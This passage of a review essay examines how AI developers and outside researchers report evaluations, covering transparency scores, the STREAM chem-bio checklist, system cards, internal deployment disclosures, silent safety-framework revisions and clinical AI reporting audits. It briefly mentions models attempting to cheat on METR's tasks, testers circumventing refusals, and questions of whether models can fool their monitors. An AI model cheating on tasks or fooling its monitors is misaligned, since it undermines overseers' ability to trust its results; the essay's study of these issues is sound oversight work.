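- 2: a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the result and its context

One study scored 186 reports that developers published with a model release and 248 sources published later. It calls the later sources third-party, but 17 came entirely from developers and another 20 covered both the developer's own models and other companies'. The average score was 0.77 for first-party reporting and 2.64 for third-party evaluations.

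Those averages exaggerate the difference. The researchers scored each release report on all seven topics, so developers got a zero for each topic they left out. They found the third-party studies by searching for evaluations of particular topics, so an outside group that never studied privacy didn't get a zero for it. The 0.77 also appears to include later publications by developers, since the quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average only about 0.56.

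Release reports contained nothing on the topic in 67% of cases. When developers did address a topic, their average score works out at about 1.7. That is a better figure to compare with the outside researchers' 2.64, and it still shows that developers gave much less detail on the topics they covered.

The next table shows how the release reports changed over time. The figures combine the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published, weighted by the number of models. The last column also includes ten models from before 2022.

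| Topic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | July–Sept 2025 | Reports with nothing on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 50% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 65% |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 54% |
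| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 59% |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 83% |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 92% |
| All topics | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Number of models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 36 | 11 | |

Environmental reporting fell the most. Some of the drop may be due to a change in who was releasing models, since academic and non-profit developers scored more than twice as high on this topic as companies. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

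The overall score recovered from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third. The rise is encouraging but fragile, because only 11 models came out that quarter and a few thorough reports could have produced it. Scores for environmental costs and labour did not recover at all.

### Why developers leave topics out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 and promised them anonymity. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another interviewee called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad.

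The interviewees said sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to define and because a chatbot that produces hate speech can embarrass the company. Several also described practical obstacles. One cited the lack of good evaluations for most of these topics and the time needed to design new ones, and another cited a shortage of research staff. A third described computing providers that refuse to reveal even the postcode area of a data centre, which makes emissions hard to estimate.

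Companies give public reasons for withholding information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited trade secrets, the risk that attackers could tamper with training data, and the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impact.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the omissions on privacy and labour mainly to missing methods and those on environmental costs to choice, because developers used to report environmental costs and then stopped. The evidence that the environmental omissions are a choice is strong. Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Llama 4 even though, as Google points out, the industry lacks a standard method. Other developers could also publish estimates and explain how they made them. A developer whose computing provider withholds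 the data has a better excuse, and could name the provider.

A lack of methods is a less convincing explanation for gaps in disclosure about labour. Measuring the psychological effects of moderation work is difficult, but a company doesn't need a new method to disclose where its data workers live and what it pays them. On privacy, the average score rose from zero to 0.64 in one quarter, so at least some developers had something to report. Better tests would still help, since a company may reasonably hesitate to publish a result from a method it distrusts.

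Bias falls somewhere in between. Reuel and colleagues' data contain 465 third-party entries on bias, most of them detailed, although one interviewee argued that bias depends so much on context that no evaluations exist for it. Those tests may be imperfect, but developers could run them too. A lack of methods is not a convincing explanation when a developer stops publishing results on a topic that outsiders regularly report on.

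The interviews are better evidence of what motives exist than of how common they are. Ten people cannot represent the industry, and someone who works on evaluations may not know why executives or lawyers removed a section. But the interviewees had little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own employers, so their accounts deserve some weight.

### Why xAI scored both 14 and 80

xAI, which develops the Grok models, got 14 out of 100 in the transparency index and zero on all seven of Reuel and colleagues' topics. In the automated scoring by Mamirov and colleagues, it got about 80%.

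The weighting seems at first to explain the difference. Mamirov and colleagues weighted their score towards safety and gave training data, hardware, software and energy a combined 20%, so a company could publish nothing on those four subjects and still score 80%. In the transparency index, 34 of the 100 points depend on upstream information, and xAI earned very few of them.

But the weights cannot explain most of the gap. xAI also scored zero on the index's indicators for risks and for safeguards built into the model, so giving those more weight would have lowered its score. Even if Wan and colleagues had removed every upstream indicator, xAI would have earned at most 14 of the remaining 66 points, or 21%.

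The timing probably matters more. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 and found that it concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. They do not state which xAI models were among the 50 they scored. If they used Grok 4.1, much of the improvement may be real. xAI (2025) last updated its framework for handling catastrophic and other significant risks on December 30, after both teams had published their scores.

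The two teams also set different standards. A company gets full credit for its risk evaluations in the transparency index only if it publishes the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them and names its outside evaluators. Mamirov and colleagues asked only for substantive detail on each topic. Their automated ratings may also be too high, but finding out by how much would require rescoring the same documents by hand.

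Other scoring systems produce equally large differences. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The 39 models it covers average 64.1%. Two of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models score 31 out of 42, or 74%, whereas Llama 4 earned Meta 31 out of 100 in the transparency index. These scores are for different models and are based on different questions.

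For xAI, the scores on individual topics are more useful than either total. The Grok 4.1 card is a good starting point for a customer who wants to know how Grok responds to dangerous requests. Someone investigating what data went into Grok 3 would find almost nothing, and the 80% score would mislead them.

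## Close readings of frontier safety documents

A company can get credit in an index for publishing a safety test even when outsiders can't tell whether the test was any good. To find that out, someone has to read the report line by line with a more specific checklist. Researchers have done this for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have also studied how companies revise their safety frameworks, the policies that say which capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

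### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks. The criteria fall into six groups: threat relevance, test construction, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The team revised the list after feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and they cite CONSORT as a precedent.

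Under threat relevance, developers should describe who might misuse the model and how, state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, and give at least one sample question with an answer. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a high score is alarming, because a biology test may consist of textbook facts or of laboratory problems that usually only experienced scientists can solve. Some scores are also informative in only one direction. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score only means the developer should test further.

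Test construction covers the number of questions, their format, and who wrote the answer key and graded the answers. Small tests give noisy results. If a model gets half the questions right on a 33-question test, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 33% to 67%, compared with 44% to 56% on a 300-question test. Developers often use another AI model to grade long answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favoured models from their own family. Readers can't rule out that bias if they don't know which model did the grading.

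Developers should report the exact version of the model they tested, the safeguards that were active and their elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort they used to draw out the model's best performance. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the knowledge, that it refused to answer or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45%, but it was right on 75% of the questions it attempted, and someone who got around the refusals might get similar accuracy on the rest.

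McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report a model's average or best performance, a measure of uncertainty, and results under different test conditions. In another of their invented examples, a model averages 47% under standard conditions but scores 64% when testers add supporting software, allow more time and keep the best of five attempts. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know how much a determined user could improve the model's performance.

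Scores also need a baseline, usually the results of human experts. Developers should report who the experts were, how long they had, what they could look up and how the testers motivated them. Experts with little time or motivation score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a model only with its predecessors can make it look safer than it is, because each release can look like a small step even after the models have overtaken the experts.

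The criteria on interpretation cover how the developer reached its conclusion. They include which results it relied on, what evidence would have changed the conclusion, how much better it expects models to get in the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Without any of this, a reader can't tell whether the tests could have changed the conclusion or the company would have reached it anyway.

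McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that readers could find in the benchmark's original paper. This is harsh, but it measures what readers will learn from the report. McCaslin and colleagues also think a report has too little information for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. As with other reporting checklists, even a perfect score would not be evidence of safety.

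### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had worked on STREAM. The three reports were among the most detailed available at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to assess, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its evaluations.

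If partial reporting counts, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. On the same basis, the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. Only eight criteria were fully met for even one test in any of the reports.

No developer was best at everything. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, which the other two did not, but left out the human scores that both of them gave. By copying the best example of each item, a developer could have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. (The total is 23 and not 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

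The Gemini results look very different when human scores are included. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than the model did. A later retest on the harder version showed that the test's format also affected o3's score.

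Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. Reed and colleagues single out three:

- **Sample questions.** Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The reports contained some basic information, but not enough to judge whether better prompts or tools would have raised the scores.
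- **Conditions that would falsify the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally. Neither explained which combination of results would have led it to assign a higher level of risk.

The last omission is the most serious for anyone relying on the company's verdict, because a developer that sets the conditions only after seeing the results can always find a reason to discount a high score.

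Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, then all three settled the disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one researcher initially assessed the Gemini report. The researchers also invited each company to dispute the findings. The difference between 5 criteria and 11 would remain even though other readers might score a few items differently. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so in some cases they may not have thought of an item.

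### System cards in 2026

There seems to be no published STREAM assessment of any 2026 card, so it is unclear whether they would score higher. They are long. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, roughly two hours of reading. In the review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skips much of OpenAI's November card because the content looks exactly as one would expect. A less experienced reader would have trouble knowing what to skip, and even more trouble noticing what was missing.

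The structure of the newer cards does address one of STREAM's concerns. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests used to assess "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities, two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. Another section holds "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which tests informed each decision, but they also need to know what scores would have changed it. The card also includes a change log.

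Reports of AI test results usually omit some of the settings needed to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where both a developer and an outside group had reported results, the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

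The data cover all kinds of benchmarks, not just safety tests. Some come from a community database, whose contributors may have left out settings that the original documents reported. Still, the settings appear to matter, because when several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

### Third-party tests in developers' cards

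Developers now include outside testers' work in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The institute also tested how well people can monitor the model. These sections take up only about four of the 70 pages that precede the assessment of dangerous capabilities. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November card contains a report on Claude Mythos 5.2's capabilities by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its work with a range of outside testers.

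When a developer summarises an outside test, it chooses what to include. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. In its report on a group of OpenAI models, SecureBio stated that it had not systematically checked whether users could get around the safeguards. Partly because of that uncertainty, it concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan an attack remained a critical concern. A reader told only that the models had refused dangerous requests would have been more reassured than the testers were.

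METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, depended heavily on how it scored attempts to cheat. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a developer's card gave only one of them, without the scoring rule or METR's doubts, readers would badly misjudge how much METR knew.

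Benchmarks are also only part of the evidence on biological risk, and STREAM's first version does not fully cover the rest. A working group described in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing methods for reporting and comparing a wider range of biological tests. The group distinguishes between tests of a model, tests of a finished product, tests of safeguards, and tests of how much AI improves human performance. A good result on one kind of test does not establish a good result on another. For example, a model may refuse every question in a benchmark and still help a novice who asks in smaller steps.

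### Internal deployment

Companies use their most capable models for their own research and coding, sometimes long before release. Before any customer uses it, a faulty or misaligned model could damage safety research or introduce weaknesses into the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on such internal use.

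OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on internal deployment that fits on one page, and its November card for GPT-6.2 also has a section on the subject. Both cards put it between training and model safety. The October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has no such section there, though OpenAI may discuss the subject elsewhere. Readers who compare the cards therefore can't assume that they will find the same information in each.

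Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Some of the questions they propose are quite specific:

- How long do the models usually work without a person steering them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Have staff tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?

Anthropic disclosed that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. OpenAI disclosed that researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. These disclosures show that models do important work inside the companies, but not how often anyone checks that work, which an outsider would need to know to estimate how far a mistake could spread.

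### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

When a company concludes in a system card that a model is below a danger threshold, the meaning of that conclusion depends on where the company's safety framework sets the threshold. Companies revise these frameworks, and a reader who relies on the announcement of a new version may miss changes to earlier commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens.

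Zhu compared consecutive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would tell a reader about the change. There were three possible answers:

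- **Announced.** Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog included exactly that.
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews could become less frequent.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. In the next version, only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned the change.

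The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Zhu counted 392 material changes across eight revisions, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. Silent changes alone make up 30% of the total (the lenient rate), and including the partially announced ones raises the share to 64% (the strict rate).

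| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
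| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The table omits both the best and worst performers. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. Anthropic published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five other revisions. Zhu treats their rate as zero and leaves them out of the total. The one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full had five material changes. If the other four had about as many, including all five revisions would lower the overall strict rate to about 60%.

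The rate also depends on whether one counts individual commitments or whole sections. When Zhu counted sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Zhu classed 230 of 306 changes (75%) as weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to a less binding place, counting mixed changes as weakenings. Without the mixed changes, the share is 70%. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. That suggests companies are more willing to publicise new promises than the loosening of old ones.

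On the lenient reading, however, the gap almost disappears, since 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. So companies were about equally likely to mention the subject of a change, but they were more likely to leave out how it had changed when the change was a weakening. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". A reader of the announcement would know to look at the definitions but would probably expect them to be more precise.

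The statistical evidence for the gap is weaker than the p-value of 0.022 suggests. The test treats each change as independent, but changes in the same revision share a changelog and often an author. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs may describe a revision by its main themes and overlook individual commitments.

Language models did much of the coding, and no second human coded independently. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass through 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Claude models then repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed. These checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate is much less secure because it depends on whether a vague sentence counts as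 a mention.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. Using only Claude models is also a concern, because Anthropic makes them and its framework is one of those under study. Independent human coding would be the most useful next check, and Zhu has released the materials for it.

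Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, which would go further than the explanations California and the EU already require. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this duty, although readers of the redline Zhu traced would have to work out the direction of two of the five material changes themselves. A duty that applied only to new versions would miss changes that companies make without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones.

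### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed question about modifying a pathogen or a description of working jailbreaks could help an attacker. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. Elicitation methods can be trade secrets, and details of internal use could show competitors how a company builds its models.

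Redaction deals with much of the first problem. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample question about genetically modifying a pathogen and blacked out the pathogen and the modification. A reader can still see that the model has to write a step-by-step laboratory procedure, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. Redaction is practical, since OpenAI published redacted questions in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Publishing one question also does little to contaminate a test, because the others remain private.

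Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets with summaries and short delays. For example, a company could publish a general measure of how much computing power goes to internal work instead of exact figures, and tell regulators about a new model family before it tells the public. They accept that these measures won't remove every objection. A company whose models work with little supervision may worry about its reputation, and a regulator who reads the full account may be as concerned as the public would have been.

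When a detail is too sensitive even for a redacted version, McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation. The developer shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. Under STREAM, the developer then gets credit for the item. A report could therefore score well even though some of its evidence isn't public, and readers would have to trust the independent body's statement.

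How far readers should trust an auditor's attestation depends on what the company let the auditor see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. For now, an attestation can support what a developer says about the material it shared, but it is weak evidence that the developer shared everything relevant.

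These reasons also explain only some of the omissions. An attacker or competitor would rarely benefit from knowing how many questions a test had, its margin of error or how many days staff had to review the results. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fill some gaps by copying a few details from a benchmark's published paper.

Secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold falsification conditions. A better reason is that the science is young and developers may want to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a formula. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer could still publish, before testing, an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk than it expects. It could change its interpretation later, but readers could see that it had.

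## Audits of clinical AI papers and products

Medicine already has agreed reporting checklists, so audits of clinical AI can show how much authors report when a standard exists. Auditors have checked trial reports, papers that introduce prediction models, and public documents on products that hospitals can buy.

### Randomised trials

CONSORT-AI, the list of extra items to report in trials of AI, came out in September 2020. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 randomised trials from the following two years against the list. About half tested software that works on medical images, such as a program that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. The median trial reported 90% of the items.

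That score covers 51 items, including 37 from the general CONSORT checklist. On the 14 AI items alone the median was 86%, and the gaps were concentrated in a few items. Only 20% of trials stated which version of the algorithm they used, and 42% explained whether and how others could get access to the system or its code. Among the general items, only 31% of trials gave access to the full protocol, which readers need to check whether the researchers departed from their plan.

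Without the version number, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the version tested in the trial, because a company can keep updating its software for years afterward.

As of May 2023, two of the 52 journals that published the trials required the AI-specific checklist, CONSORT-AI, and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. The CONSORT-AI group had contacted the editors of more than 110 journals.

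Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, applied the same 14 AI items to 74 reports of 73 newer trials, and the results look much worse. All but one of the trials tested a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some models explained illnesses to patients or offered mental health support, and others helped doctors make diagnoses or write notes.

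| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| What the system's output was | 100% | 94.6% |
| How the output contributed to decisions or care | 100% | 51.5% |
| How the researchers integrated the system into the trial setting | 98% | 28.4% |
| How they acquired and selected the input data | 97% | 12.2% |
| Human-AI interaction in handling the input, and the expertise needed | 97% | 33.8% |
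| Analysis of performance errors, or a reason for having none | 77% | 36.5% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4.1% |
| How they handled poor-quality or unavailable input | 63% | 0% (0 of 72) |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 41.9% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23.0% |

A simple average of the rates for all 14 items is 82% in the first audit and 49% in the second.

### Why the newer trials scored lower

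Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Ko and colleagues split each item into one or more yes-or-no questions and counted it as reported only if every applicable answer was yes. The item on poor-quality input has eight questions, including whether the authors gave the same information for the control group. Martindale and colleagues also required all the components of an item, but they published no comparable breakdown. They also waived the requirement to name the type of model in the title or abstract.

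The size of the drop follows the number of questions per item fairly closely. Rates for the three items with a single question fell by nine, five and zero points. Rates for the seven items with three or more questions fell by 40 to 85 points, except for the item on versions.

Ko and colleagues also calculated scores with partial credit. The rate for human-AI interaction rose from 33.8% to 68.7%, closing a little over half of the gap with the older trials. The rate for acquiring and selecting input rose from 12.2% to 46.2%, closing about two-fifths of it. The rate for poor-quality input rose only to 5.3%, so strict scoring explains very little of its low rate.

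The two teams also differed on items that did not apply to a trial. Martindale and colleagues counted them as reported, whereas Ko and colleagues left them out of the calculation. If four of ten trials report an item, three omit it and it does not apply to the other three, the first rule gives a reporting rate of 70% (7 of 10) and the second gives 57% (4 of 7). The difference could matter for the item on poor-quality input, because some endoscopy software automatically discards images it can't process, and 13 of the 65 older trials tested endoscopy software.

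The trials also differed. In the newer set, 38 of the 74 reports concerned tools for patients or other laypeople. Only 6 of those 38 fully explained how the system's output contributed to decisions or care, compared with all 23 reports on tools for clinicians. The fall from 100% to 51.5% on that item therefore seems to be due more to who used the tools than to a general decline in reporting.

Half of the newer reports (37) tested an off-the-shelf product such as ChatGPT. Only 5 of these fully described the technical set-up, compared with 12 of the 32 that tested a customised system. Ko and colleagues suggest that researchers may think everyone already knows how to access ChatGPT.

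Some items also fit generative AI badly. The CONSORT-AI group had in mind inputs such as scans, for which researchers can set a minimum resolution in advance. Patients chatting with a language model write the input during the trial, and no simple threshold separates good questions from bad ones. Ko and colleagues gave no credit on the item for acquiring and selecting input when users could type whatever they liked. A report could clearly state that users had this freedom and still fail the item, so the 12.2% partly measures how much control the researchers had over the input.

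The item on versions has the opposite problem, because authors can meet it without identifying what they tested. Several models have been called GPT-4, and the same model can behave differently on ChatGPT's website and through a direct connection for programmers. Answers also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions that users usually don't see) and on settings such as temperature, which controls how random they are. In one simulation that Ko and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at temperature 0 and 89.4% at temperature 1. CONSORT-AI has no item for either the prompt or the temperature, and only 20 of the 74 reports included the system prompt.

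Reporting of versions may also differ more than the similar rates, 20% and 23.0%, suggest. Ko and colleagues gave only partial credit to reports that said just "GPT-4", so more than 23% of the reports probably named some version.

Poor fit is a weaker excuse for the missing error analyses. Martindale and colleagues found it hard to define an error in AI-delivered therapy, where a bad reply may be subtle. But most of the newer reports neither fully reported an error analysis nor explained why there was none, though an explanation would take only a sentence. The same is partly true of poor-quality input. Researchers may not be able to define a bad question in advance, but they can describe what happened when people sent confusing or incomplete messages.

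### Reports that cite the guideline

Trial reports that cited CONSORT-AI were more complete. In the newer trials, the nine reports that cited it covered 64.0% of applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the other 65. In the older trials, median coverage was 96% for the ten reports that cited it and 84% for the 41 that cited no guideline.

This isn't evidence that the checklist improved the reports, because authors were not randomly assigned to use it. Careful researchers may be more likely to look up a guideline and to describe their methods fully, and they may send their work to journals with more demanding editors. Some authors may also have added the citation after they finished writing.

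The older trials provide weak evidence that such differences matter. Trials in journals that mandated the general CONSORT checklist had a median score of 86% on the AI items, compared with 79% in journals that mandated no guideline. The general checklist doesn't contain the AI items, although some of its requirements overlap with them. Martindale and colleagues suggest that these journals may have stricter editors, which would raise scores with or without CONSORT-AI. The only two trials in journals that mandated CONSORT-AI itself both scored 100%, but two trials are too few to support any conclusion.

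In the newer trials, reports that cited the guideline differed from those that didn't on only two items after correction for multiple comparisons, human-AI interaction and access to the system or code. Ko and colleagues infer that journals could fix those two gaps by enforcing the guideline. That is plausible, but a comparison of nine self-selected reports with 65 others can't establish it. The two groups didn't differ on the version item, so even authors who cited the guideline often left out what it asks for.

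### Prediction-model papers

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will suffer a later event, such as death in hospital. The usual checklist for papers on these models is TRIPOD, which has 22 main items. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 152 papers from 2018 and 2019. The median paper reported 38.7% of the applicable items, and only five stated that they followed TRIPOD.

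All-or-nothing scoring lowers these results as well. For example, 91.4% of the titles named the outcome that the model predicts, but only 4.6% contained everything TRIPOD wants in a title. An incomplete title does little harm. Other gaps are more serious:

- Only 6 of the 116 papers to which the item applied (5.2%) presented the full model, so most readers could not have rebuilt it from the paper.
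- Only 28.9% explained how the researchers handled missing data.
- Only 12.5% reported calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens to patients.

Far more papers (69.7%) reported discrimination, meaning how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. A model can do well on discrimination and still mislead doctors. A model that gives every patient a risk four times too high may rank the patients perfectly, but a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will treat people whose real risk is just over 5%.

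Andaur Navarro and colleagues note that papers on models built with conventional statistics are also poorly reported, so machine learning is not the main reason for the low scores.

TRIPOD+AI, a version of the TRIPOD reporting checklist that also covers machine learning, came out in April 2024. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* to score papers on machine-learning models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. On average, the papers reported 28.4% of the checklist's items. Papers on conventional models scored 38.1%, but that score is based on the original TRIPOD checklist.

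TRIPOD+AI has items with no counterpart in the older checklist, so the two groups were scored on different criteria, and the comparison doesn't show that machine-learning researchers are less open. All 53 papers also appeared between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI was published. One reviewer extracted most of the data, after a second had checked a 10% sample.

Other audits against TRIPOD+AI give much higher scores. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026) found a median score of about 65% across 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) found an average of 60% across 28 studies of cancer patients.

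These scores don't show that reporting has improved. The second review credited all 28 studies with specifying their model, an item that only 5.2% of papers met in the audit by Andaur Navarro and colleagues. The gap is more likely to come from a looser reading of the item in the second review than from a difference in practice between fields.

The items reported least often are more informative than the totals. Of the oesophageal cancer studies, 23% supplied the model's code and 17% considered fairness, such as whether the model worked equally well for men and women. In the other review, items on using the model in practice, including what to do with poor-quality data, had an average reporting rate of 23%.

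Studies of very sick patients still often fail to report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers 75 intensive-care studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 38 reported calibration, and only three evaluated a model prospectively, by following patients forward in time.

### One vendor's hospital models

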